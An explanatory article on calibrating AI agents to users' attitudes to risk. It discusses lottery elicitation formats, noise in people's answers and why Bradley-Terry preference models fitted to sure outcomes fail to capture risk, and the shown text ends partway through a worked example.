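# Learning users' attitudes to risk from lottery choices and self-reports

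## What it means to match an agent to a user's attitude to risk

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for a user with little supervision. It buys the plane ticket or moves the savings, where an ordinary chatbot would only give advice. Few such actions have certain results, so the agent has to take risks with the user's money or time, and people differ a good deal in how much risk they want it to take. A person's *risk attitude* is how willing they are to give up average payoff for certainty, or the reverse. *Calibration* means setting an agent's risk attitude to match its user's. One way is to ask the user to choose between gambles, fit a mathematical model to the answers and let the agent act on the model. Behavioural economists have asked people such questions for decades, so there is plenty of evidence about how reliable the answers are.

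*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a Rethink Priorities project, uses the example of two diners to explain why agents need to be calibrated to users' attitudes to risk. Nate and Kate are each planning an evening out. Restaurant A is new and fashionable but doesn't take reservations. Restaurant B is mediocre, but they can book a table there. Both diners value a dinner at A more than twice as much as a dinner at B, think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at A, and are certain they can get into B. Nate tries his luck at A, but Kate would rather be safe and books B.

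If Nate and Kate each have an assistant with a full record of their tastes and an accurate estimate of the odds, the two assistants have identical information. Any fixed rule for turning that information into a plan will therefore send Nate and Kate to the same restaurant, and one of them will be annoyed. The assistants also need information about each diner's attitude to risk, which better data about restaurants would not provide.

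Agents already book restaurants for people. Madikane (2026), in *Booking restaurants in South Africa has just got easier with AI*, announced a booking agent inside Google's search engine, and Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) describes British restaurants having trouble with requests from personal agents. An assistant that nobody has calibrated may not be neutral about risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that some language models showed a consistent risk attitude of their own in navigation, medical triage and investment tasks. Without calibration, Nate and Kate would presumably both get the model's attitude.

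### Lotteries and what a sure thing is worth

A *lottery*, in this literature, is an option that comes with a stated list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Going to restaurant A is a lottery with a 0.5 chance of a good dinner and a 0.5 chance of none. *Utility* is a measure of how much a person values an outcome, and the *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

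EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose that dinner at A has a utility of 10, dinner at B a utility of 4, and going home hungry a utility of 0. Trying for A then has an expected utility of 5, compared with 4 for booking B. Somebody who maximises expected utility tries for A, as Nate does but Kate does not.

She may have good reason, since the average leaves out a lot. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with three bets whose payoffs are already in units of utility. The first is a fair coin toss to win 10 or lose 1. The second is the same toss to win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001. The third is a draw from a million balls, where one ball wins 5,499,999 and every other ball loses 1. All three have an expected utility of exactly 4.5, but hardly anybody would be indifferent between them.

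A *risk-averse* person prefers a sure amount to a lottery with the same average payoff. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between the two, and a risk-seeking person prefers the lottery. Economists measure this attitude with the *certainty equivalent*, which is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as a given lottery. For example, a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing has an average payoff of $50. If a user would be just as happy with a sure $25, then $25 is her certainty equivalent, and she is giving up half of the average payoff to avoid the uncertainty. This is at the high end of the range that Clatterbuck and colleagues report, in which people commonly give up between 20% and 50%.

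In the textbook account, extra money matters less to this user the more she has. If her utility for money is its square root, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as a sure $25. Economists often describe how much such a curve bends with a single number, the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*, which is r in the formula u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r). At r = 0 the curve is a straight line and the person is risk neutral. The square root corresponds to r = 0.5, and higher values mean more aversion to risk.

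### Does Kate just have different tastes?

The square root puts the user's caution inside her utilities, and one could treat Kate the same way. On this view, she and Nate never agreed about the restaurants, because she values B for its reliability as well as its food. Her utilities therefore differ from his, and there is no separate attitude to risk to measure.

Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that many theorists work like this, but they prefer to keep the risk attitude separate. Part of their case is a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Offer people either $1 million for certain, or a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. Then offer them either an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Most now go for the $5 million. Set the utility of nothing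 at zero, and the preference for the certain million implies

u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m), or 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m).

The preference for the 10% chance of $5 million implies 0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m), which is the opposite. So no assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both choices. A defender of expected utility can still account for them by letting the same sum have different utilities in different contexts, but this makes the theory somewhat more complicated.

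Their other argument would hold even if the two descriptions fitted people's choices equally well. Suppose a third diner, Tate, is risk neutral but dislikes the food at A. Tate and Kate both book B, but for different reasons. If A starts taking reservations, Kate's assistant should switch to A and Tate's should stay with B. An assistant that had stored only "prefers B" for each of them could not tell them apart.

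Some existing theories keep the two ingredients separate. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is the least the person can get, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by an adjusted version of its probability. A cautious person shrinks those probabilities, for instance by squaring them. If Kate does this with the utilities above, trying for A is worth 0 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 to her, which is less than the 4 she gets from B. Nate doesn't adjust the probability, so trying for A is worth 5 to him. They can therefore make different bookings even though they have the same tastes and face the same odds.

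### What calibration would involve

Whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk is a further question. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast a *proxy*, which represents the user and so should take risks as the user would, with an *off-the-shelf tool*, whose risk attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. They imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser makes a wild bet with her retirement savings and happens to win. She has lost nothing if she was cautious only as a way to get money, but if she minds the gamble itself, she has lost something even though she is richer. The case for a proxy is stronger for a client who minds the gamble itself.

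If the developer wants a proxy, Clatterbuck and colleagues divide the work into three steps. The developer collects the user's behaviour or judgements under uncertainty, fits or constructs a model of the attitude behind them, and uses the model to choose actions that the user will approve of. They expect most of the problems to come from the human side of this process, and they doubt that better machine learning will solve them.

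It is not obvious, to begin with, which preferences to collect. *Stated preferences* are what people say they prefer, and *revealed preferences* are what their actual choices imply. A traveller who says that she hates to cut it fine, and who reaches the gate with two minutes to spare every time, has one of each. (Clatterbuck and colleagues also mention "deep" preferences, the ones that would best serve a person's real values, but set them aside as the hardest to elicit.)

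Choices between lotteries can count as stated or revealed preferences, depending on whether the choices have consequences. Clatterbuck and colleagues count hypothetical choices as stated preferences because they have no consequences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had people choose between lotteries that could determine a cash bonus. They treat those choices as revealed preferences, in contrast to instructions that the same people wrote for an AI agent. It helps to check whether the choices had consequences before comparing results.

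Any method of collecting preferences can also have low validity or low reliability. *Validity* is whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. If Kate arrives at airports early because her bus runs once every two hours, her arrival times are poor evidence of caution. *Reliability* is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. If users give quite different answers on Monday and Friday, with no change in their attitudes, most of the spread in their scores is noise. A measure can be very reliable and still have low validity, as when the bus timetable makes Kate early every time.

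### Three methods and the data they need

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied ways to make a language model generally helpful, honest and harmless. They started with prompting as a simple baseline, then compared imitation learning with preference modelling. Preference modelling did much better than imitation when the options could be ranked on a scale, such as better and worse summaries, and about equally well when the only labels were pass and fail. Clatterbuck and colleagues borrow these methods for the narrower task of matching an agent to one person's attitude to risk, and ask what data each method would need.

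**Imitation learning** needs observed behaviour. For Kate this might be several years of bookings, ideally with a record of the restaurants she passed over and the evenings that went badly. The developer can train the agent to reproduce her actions directly, or to infer the goal behind them and pursue it in new situations. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list some difficulties with inferring goals from demonstrations in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is generally impossible to identify a person's goal robustly from behaviour alone, and people often do not behave as they would want a machine to behave for them, as when a man who drives too fast does not want a taxi that does the same.

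**Prompting** needs a *self-report*, meaning a person's own description of their risk attitude or past behaviour. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example "Make a restaurant reservation for me, and be risk averse!" This takes little effort, and it works to the extent that users know their own attitude and can describe it. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller did not want but never thought to rule out. Language models also tend to apply instructions too widely, so an agent asked to be cautious about a restaurant reservation might become cautious about everything.

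**Preference modelling** needs comparisons or ratings of options. For comparisons, the user repeatedly chooses between two options. The developer fits a *reward function*, a score for outcomes that predicts these choices, usually with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, and the agent tries to maximise that score. Users do not have to explain or demonstrate anything. Someone who could neither write nor describe a good song can still say which of two songs she prefers. Kaufmann and colleagues add that comparisons are much easier to give than demonstrations, and that they elicit what a person wants from the machine, which may differ from what that person would do.

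To learn a user's attitude to risk, an agent can ask them to choose between lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a travel agent could offer one itinerary with a 0.4 chance of taking 14 hours and a 0.6 chance of taking 16, and another with a 0.4 chance of taking 8 hours and a 0.6 chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a user who cares only about total time and picks the first is showing risk aversion. They think two general weaknesses of this method are especially serious for risk. People find it hard to choose between options of similar quality, and a reward function fitted in one domain may not carry over to another, just as a person's taste in rap may be a poor guide to their taste in opera.

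In practice, these pairings of method and data are not strict. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) proposes surveying the user, fitting a utility function to the answers, using that function to choose between pairs of options, and then aligning a language model with those choices. It considers doing this through either prompting or further training. Ellis and Huang gave a language model people's lottery choices directly, with no reward function in between. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant facts about the user, and warns that training on individual preferences takes a lot of data from each person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for combining prompts for the immediate context with training for stable long-term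 preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues also expect methods to be mixed, and say they care more about the kind of data than the name of the method.

### The argument against learning from lotteries

Their objection to preference modelling is therefore mostly an objection to what goes into it. The authors also posted a short summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems*, and between them the two versions give an argument that runs roughly as follows:

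1. To calibrate an agent by preference modelling, a developer needs users' rankings of lotteries, and in practice these will be hypothetical choices, because an agent's set-up questions are unlikely to pay out.
2. Hypothetical choices are less valid indicators of a person's risk attitude than actual behaviour.
3. Rankings of lotteries are less reliable indicators than people's self-reports about their general risk attitude and track record.
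4. So an agent may serve users better if it sorts them into existing risk classes than if it learns a reward function from their lottery choices.

The classes would come from one question about willingness to take risks, which places each user in one of five groups.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions beyond the premises. The first is that the quality of the available data should determine the choice of method, so a developer with good self-reports and poor lottery choices should pick a method that uses self-reports. The second is that a finely adjusted model fitted to noisy answers will fit the noise as well as the attitude, and then predict badly, so Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer a coarse model when the data are poor. They conclude only that classes "may outperform" learning, and they allow an agent to start from a class and then adjust to the user within a particular domain.

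The evidence on each premise comes up in turn below, beginning with how researchers put lotteries to people in the first place.

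## How people are asked about lotteries, and how coarse their answers are

An agent's set-up screen could present lotteries to a user as a list, as single pairs or as a menu, all of which economists have used. The format affects how much work the user has to do and how much a developer can learn from the answers.

### The price list

A *price list* is an ordered table in which every row offers a choice between a safer lottery and a riskier one. The best-known example comes from Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, who gave it to 212 people, mostly students, at three American universities. The safer lottery, option A, pays either $2.00 or $1.60. The riskier one, option B, pays either $3.85 or $0.10. Only the chance of getting the higher payoff changes from row to row, and within a row it is the same for A and B. These are seven of the ten rows:

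| Row | Chance of higher payoff | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | r at which A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | none |

Holt and Laury described the chances as throws of a ten-sided die and did not show participants the averages or the values of r. They had everyone choose A or B in every row, then picked one row at random and played the chosen lottery for money. They measured risk attitude by the number of times a person chose A.

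A risk-neutral person picks the option with the higher average payoff. A's average is 16 cents higher than B's in row 4 and 18 cents lower in row 5, so this person picks A in the first four rows and B in the rest. In row 10 even the most cautious person should pick B, because it pays $3.85 for certain.

A user whose utility for money is its square root has r = 0.5. In row 6, her expected utility is 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.35 for A and 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 = 1.30 for B, so she picks A. In row 7, it is 1.37 for A and 1.47 for B, so she switches to B after six safe choices. People prefer A in row 6 if their r is above 0.41 and B in row 7 if it is below 0.68, so six safe choices place r somewhere between 0.41 and 0.68.

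Two users in this range could give identical answers to all ten questions and still value the same lottery very differently. For a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, r = 0.41 implies a certainty equivalent of about $31, and r = 0.68 implies about $11.

Ten choices between A and B can form 1,024 patterns, but someone who switches at most once, from A to B, can produce only eleven of them, from no safe choices to ten. Holt and Laury merged these into nine classes, from "highly risk loving" to "stay in bed". The list sorted people even more coarsely than that. When they played for the low payoffs above, about three quarters of the results were four, five or six safe choices.

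Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a travel agent could use the same format for flights. One row would offer their two itineraries, one with a long layover that takes 14 or 16 hours in total and one with a short layover that takes 8 or 20. If the chance of the shorter time rises from 0.4 to 0.6 for both, the long-layover trip averages 14.8 hours and the short-layover trip 12.8. A traveller who still picks the long layover accepts two more hours on average to avoid the risk of a 20-hour journey. A full list would raise the chance step by step until the traveller switched. This would rank travellers by caution, but it would not give a value of r on Holt and Laury's scale, which describes gains of money. To get one, the developer would first have to decide how bad each extra hour is.

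### Single pairs and ordered menus

A single pair is much easier to explain. The user picks one of two lotteries, and the system records the choice. If row 6 were the only question, choosing A would show that r is above 0.41, and choosing B that it is below. Another pair could narrow the range from the other side. In practice, the pairs often differ in several ways at once, and then the answers cannot be ordered along a single scale. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that the developer has to estimate the attitude statistically, which takes a batch of answers. Ellis and Huang gave their AI agents each participant's choices from 13 pairs.

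Some pairs are easier to interpret because one option is a sure amount. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) describes questions in which the risky lottery always has the same two outcomes, while its probabilities and the sure amount vary. Suppose the outcomes are $0 and $100, with utilities of 0 and 1. If someone takes the probabilities at face value and prefers a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100, her utility for $40 must be at least 0.5. Each answer adds an inequality like this, gradually narrowing the range of utility curves she could have.

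With an ordered menu, the user picks a favourite from several lotteries arranged by risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues give an example with three options: a 10% chance of $100, a coin toss between $10 and $1, or a sure $4. Their average payoffs are $10, $5.50 and $4. If the user's utility has the form that r describes, she picks the 10% chance of $100 when r is below about 0.23, the coin toss when r is between 0.23 and 0.64, and the sure $4 when r is above 0.64. This menu does not distinguish risk-neutral users from risk-seeking ones, because both pick the 10% chance of $100.

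Savers may have been asked about risk in this way when choosing a portfolio for a retirement plan. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a Charles Schwab table of conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios. Between 1970 and 2014, the conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14.0%, while the aggressive one would have returned 10.0% a year with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A saver can pick one without doing any arithmetic, but the provider learns only which of three groups she belongs to.

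Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, argue that a single visit to a casino does not show that someone is consistently risk-loving, and that a price list is more convincing because people have to take the risky option repeatedly. But lists are harder to understand. They gave 97 economics undergraduates in Bari one price list and one menu each, with 24 unpaid practice rounds in which the students rolled a die and wrote down what they would have won. Even in this group, 25 students completed only one of the two tasks correctly. Students who made mistakes in the practice rounds for the price list were more likely to become more risk averse in their final choices, but there was no such pattern for the menus. Caferra and colleagues put this down to limited understanding of the task, which would mean that some of the apparent caution in price-list answers comes from confusion.

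### When careless answers look like a risk attitude

Carelessness can have a similar effect, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose that a user's real preferences would lead to s safe choices on a ten-row list, but that she answers a share e of the rows at random. Where she really prefers A, she picks it with probability 1 − e/2. Where she really prefers B, she picks A with probability e/2. Her expected number of safe choices is

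s(1 − e/2) + (10 − s)(e/2) = (1 − e)s + 5e.

With e = 0.3, a very cautious user who should make 8 safe choices makes 7.1 on average, and a risk-loving user who should make 2 makes 2.9. Random answers move everyone's average number of safe choices towards five. A user who answered every question at random would average five, which counts as "slightly risk averse" on Holt and Laury's list.

One sign of carelessness is switching back. Somebody who has moved from A to B has no good reason to return to A further down the list, where B is even better. In Holt and Laury's first low-payoff task, 28 of 212 people did so, and in the last one 14 did. The share was somewhat higher, between 8% and 10%, when the large payoffs were hypothetical. Most people who switched back still had a clear division between a block of As and a block of Bs, so Holt and Laury kept them in the data and counted their safe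 choices. Leaving them out typically changed the averages by less than 0.2 of a choice.

This is fairly reassuring. If participants made mistakes independently on each row, one with e = 0.3 would switch back about 70% of the time, so few of these participants can have made independent mistakes that often. But a price list shows all its rows at once, so someone who has not understood it can still tick A down to an arbitrary row and B after it, which looks perfectly consistent. If all eleven switch points are equally likely, the average is again five safe choices, and the bias is the same as before.

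Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, showed that this bias can produce a false finding. Several earlier experiments had reported that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. Andersson and colleagues suspected that these people made more mistakes, which the price lists happened to record as safe choices.

To test this, they built two lists with different payoffs and gave them online, for real money, to a random sample of Danish adults. Every lottery was a coin toss. On the first list, the safer option paid 30 or 50 crowns, and the riskier one paid 5 crowns or an amount that rose from 60 to 220. A risk-neutral person would make only two safe choices on this list, so a slip adds a safe choice in eight rows and removes one in the other two. By the formula above, the expected number of safe choices is 2 + 3e. On the second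 list, a risk-neutral person would make five safe choices and a moderately cautious person more than five, so slips would tend to make a typical participant look bolder.

The participants also solved matrix puzzles from a standard intelligence test. People with higher scores made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.073) and more on the second (+0.114). The correlations also had opposite signs among the 905 people whom Andersson and colleagues could compare on both lists. Higher scorers are unlikely to be both more and less averse to risk than other people, so random answering better explains the results. Cognitive ability explains only about 1% of the differences in the number of safe choices. But the error could be much larger for an individual user who answers carelessly, and its direction would depend on the payoffs the developer chose.

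In a follow-up, *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018) found that pooling the two lists reduced the bias but did not remove it. They also had to fit a model in which the amount of noise could vary with age, education and test score. Cognitive ability was then linked to noise and no longer to risk aversion. Few people setting up a travel assistant will want to make as many choices as this approach needs.

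### The pull of the middle row

People may also take cues from the layout of a list. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that its order and range will anchor users, for example by drawing them to rows in a particular place. Researchers have tested this by adding or removing rows so that the same attitude corresponds to a different position on the page. Andersson and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found the evidence mostly consistent with people favouring a switch point near the middle. In one experiment with a small sample, however, a change meant to lower measured risk aversion raised it. In another, with 550 people, participants were drawn to the middle.

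Andersson and colleagues point out that random answering would produce much the same pattern, so these experiments do not show that people deliberately aim for the centre. Either way, the pattern is a practical problem for developers, because whoever sets the range of the list also influences the result for every user who is unsure or not paying attention.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a better interface could help, such as a slider that the user drags to the point where she would switch from A to B. This replaces ten decisions with one and makes it impossible to switch back, but switching back is one of the few signs that a user has not understood the question. A slider seems less likely to help with anchoring, since it also has a middle and a starting position.

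### Choosing the next question

Another remedy is to ask fewer, better-chosen questions. Most rows of a price list are unnecessary for any given user, because someone who picks B in row 4 will presumably pick B in row 8 too. If the system starts near the middle and halves the remaining range each time, it can find which of eleven possible switch points is the user's with at most four questions.

The general version of this idea starts with a probability for each attitude that the user might have. Before each question, the system calculates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty on average, and asks the best one. This average reduction is the *expected information gain*:

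EIG(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, q)]

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Suppose that a user's attitude to risk, r, is equally likely to be 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, which makes two bits of uncertainty. Row 8 of Holt and Laury's list gives no information, because all four kinds of user would pick B. Row 5 separates r = 0 from the rest and gives 0.81 bits. Row 6 divides the four possibilities evenly and gives a full bit. Choosing questions well makes better use of careful answers, but it cannot make up for careless ones. If the user answers at random 30% of the time, row 6 gives only 0.39 bits.

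Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, tested this kind of selection on people's taste in news. A language model listed ten features of articles, such as whether they discuss science. A statistical model chose the most informative pair of options, and the language model described the pair in ordinary words. After five minutes of questions, the system predicted which article the user would prefer in each of 15 pairs. With about 40 people in each condition, it learned preferences better than a version in which the language model chose the pairs by itself. It also predicted choices better than the users' own rankings of the features did, which supports learning from comparisons. But the study did not include lotteries, and people probably find it easier to judge whether they like science news than how they feel about a 60% chance of $3.85.

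*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* provides more direct evidence, applying adaptive selection to questions about risk and about waiting for money. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a survey of 2,000 Americans with real payoffs, they were also more stable over time and quicker to collect. These results are the best reason to think that the weaknesses of price lists come partly from the format, which a developer could fix. The survey also found a stronger relationship between risk aversion and cognitive ability than other methods do, whereas Andersson and colleagues found none after allowing for noise, though both groups blame measurement error for misleading earlier results.

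Choosing questions adaptively may add less than a good starting guess about the user. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a chatbot could learn what style of explanation a new user likes. Their system first learned from other users which preferences tend to go together. With five adaptive questions, it closed 24% of the gap between knowing only the average preferences and knowing the user's full profile, compared with 21% for five random questions. The adaptive version saved about one question per user, and most of the benefit came from the data about other people. The users were simulated, and Bose and colleagues note that real users would be noisier and less consistent.

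Users can also give up before the end. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) factors in the chance of getting a reply when selecting questions, so a slightly less informative question can be chosen if people are more likely to answer it.

Early mistakes are a more serious problem for adaptive methods than for a fixed list, because each answer determines what comes next. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) assumes that users make no errors, and acknowledges that a wrong answer can permanently rule out the user's true utility function. Suppose that a user with r = 0.8 sees row 6 first and clicks B by accident. A system that treats every answer as correct will conclude that r is below 0.41 and will never show her row 7, where choosing A would have contradicted that conclusion. A system that works with probabilities,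 like that of Handa and colleagues, only lowers the probability of high values of r and can recover after a few more answers. How quickly it recovers depends on the error rate it assumes, which has to come from the model that the developer fits to the answers.

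## How a preference model turns lottery choices into a reward function

People answer inconsistently, so a developer needs a model that allows for mistakes. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option a score, s, and makes the chance that a user prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When two options have equal scores, each is chosen half the time. The higher-scoring option is chosen 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, 90% when they differ by 2.2, and 99% when they differ by 4.6.

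The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula from a simpler idea, in which every option has a hidden strength and its chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two options' strengths. Suppose Kate prefers dinner at A to dinner at B 90% of the time, and prefers B to no dinner 90% of the time. Strengths of 81, 9 and 1 fit both figures, because 81/(81 + 9) and 9/(9 + 1) both equal 0.9. The scores are the natural logarithms of the strengths, or about 4.4, 2.2 and 0. Adding the same number to all three scores would not change any prediction, so the developer can set the score for no dinner to zero.

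A real user supplies individual answers rather than percentages. The developer looks for the scores that minimise a *loss*, summed over all the answers:

Loss = −Σ ln P(the option that the user chose)

A computer starts with arbitrary scores and calculates how probable they make each answer. It adjusts the scores slightly to make the whole set of answers more probable, and repeats this until no adjustment helps. An answer predicted with 90% probability adds 0.11 to the loss, while one predicted with 10% probability adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. If Kate picks A over B on nine evenings out of ten, the best-fitting difference between their scores is 2.2. If she picks A on all ten, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the developer has to limit the scores another way.

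### Why sure outcomes do not reveal a risk attitude

Suppose Kate's assistant has these scores and must choose between booking B and trying for A, which has a 50% chance of a table. The obvious method is to treat the scores as utilities and weight them by probability. Trying for A then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.2, the same as booking B.

A second user also prefers A to B 90% of the time, but she prefers B to no dinner 99% of the time. Her scores are 6.8 for A, 4.6 for B and 0 for no dinner. Trying for A is worth 3.4, well below 4.6, so her assistant books B. Neither user has answered any questions about risk. The second assistant is more cautious only because its user more consistently preferred a mediocre dinner to none.

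Noise that affects all the answers in the same proportion would not change how cautious Kate's assistant is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling the noise in this model is equivalent to halving every difference in score, so a user who used to label a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time. If this happened to all of Kate's answers, her scores would be 2.2, 1.1 and 0, and the two plans would still tie, because the assistant's caution depends on how consistent she is about one pair compared with another.

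Careless clicking shrinks the scores by different proportions. Suppose the second user answers 30% of the questions at random, so that she now picks A over B 78% of the time and B over no dinner 84% of the time. Her assistant should try for A only when the chance of a table is above 68%, but these scores make it try whenever the chance is above 57%.

A deeper problem is that nothing in Kate's answers makes the logarithm the right quantity to average. An assistant that averaged her strengths instead would fit her answers equally well, but it would value the attempt at A at 41 and B at 9, and so would try for A. *Utility Engineering* (2025) explains that preferences over sure outcomes determine a utility function only up to monotonic transformations, which means that any numbers in the same order fit those preferences. Utilities of 10, 4 and 0 are in the same order as 10, 6 and 0, but the first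 set favours trying for A and the second favours B.

Real systems may have this problem too. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a well-known preference-learning agent through simple grid worlds built to test its attitude to risk. They warn that the way the questions are structured may leave the data with no information about risk. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, make a similar point about robots. In a standard question, the user compares two fixed paths and picks the better one, but a robot in a real corridor faces a range of possible outcomes, including a small chance of hitting someone.

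### Does consistency measure how much people care?

*Ordinal* information puts options in order, and *cardinal* information also gives the size of the gaps between them. Each answer to a comparison is ordinal. The Bradley–Terry model infers cardinal scores from these answers by assuming that people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger.

This assumption is plausible. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes how standard methods infer the strength of a preference this way, since larger differences in utility push the choice probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Some experimental evidence also suggests that the strength of people's preferences affects how reliably they choose.

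But people can be very consistent about things that hardly matter. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved version in both cases, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so nobody can observe how consistent people are about that pair. More generally, they prove that no training method using only ordinal comparisons can always find the language model people would most prefer.

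Their solution is to ask how much an annotator would pay for each improvement. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which annotators reported took only about 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices. We would expect the first model to have some advantage, because it was trained on the kind of number it had to predict, but the result still suggests that the choices alone left out a good deal about how much each improvement mattered.

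But this would not be enough to calibrate an agent. Whitfill and Slocum assume that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1. That is reasonable for comparing improvements, but it rules out the curved utility function that economists use to describe risk aversion. Nate and Kate might both pay $50 for dinner at A and $20 for dinner at B. A 50% chance of A is then valued at $25, more than the $20 for B, so both assistants will try for A, although only Nate wants that.

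*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, a trained model can fall far short of the best one available. The same is true when the answers contain Bradley–Terry noise. The paper finds that training mainly suppresses robust strategies, which do reasonably well whatever happens. For example, an assistant might show Kate pairs of completed trips to the airport, one where she left early and one where she left late. Leaving late saves her an hour nine times out of ten and makes her miss the flight the tenth time. She will prefer the late trip in 90% of the pairs, so a system that counts wins will learn to favour leaving late.

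One could also ask for ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry scores are only relative and give no threshold for an acceptable response, so it adds labels of good, normal and bad. These labels would identify a missed flight as a bad outcome, but they would not show how many saved hours make up for one.

### Fitting the lotteries themselves

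Questions about lotteries can fill this gap. Suppose Kate books B whenever the chance of a table at A is below 63%, and tries for A whenever it is higher. If she maximises expected utility, B must be worth 63% as much to her as A, or 6.3 if A is worth 10. Each answer is still ordinal, but the probabilities provide a unit of measurement. The result now depends on where she switches, not on how consistently she prefers B to no dinner.

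To allow for mistakes, the developer can use the same logistic formula with expected utilities in place of scores:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(EU(X) − EU(Y))/n)

Here n is the *noise scale*, and a larger n means the user's answers are more random. For choices about money, the developer can again compute the utilities with u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r). The developer then needs only two numbers, r and n, to describe a user, and can estimate both by minimising the same loss as before.

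Economists have used this model or close relatives of it for decades, but it has a serious flaw. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) proved in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (later published in the *Journal of Political Economy*) that, beyond some level of risk aversion, the model predicts that more cautious people will choose the riskier lottery *more* often. This happens for every pair of lotteries in which one is riskier and neither is plainly better.

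Take a choice between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or $10, with a noise scale of 1:

| r | Certainty equivalent of the lottery | Chance of taking $40, standard model | Chance of taking $40, noise in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $55 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | $43 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 1 | $32 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 2 | $18 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 3 | $14 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The lottery's certainty equivalent falls steadily as r rises, so a user with r = 3 should strongly prefer the $40. Yet the standard model in the third column predicts that she is about equally likely to choose either option.

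The problem comes from the units of utility. At r = 0.5, the two options have utilities of about 12.6 and 13.2, so noise with a scale of 1 matters but doesn't hide the difference. At r = 3, the difference is only about 0.002, so the model predicts a nearly 50-50 choice. Multiplying the utilities by 1,000 would leave the preferences they describe unchanged, but it would turn that prediction into a confident one.

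This causes two problems for estimation. First, the same behaviour can fit two quite different people. A 51% chance of taking the $40 fits both r = 2 and r = 0.65, where the lottery is worth just under $40. Second, at this noise scale no value of r gives a chance above 56%. If a user takes the $40 nine times out of ten, the best-fitting r is still the one at that peak, about 0.9, however cautious she really is.

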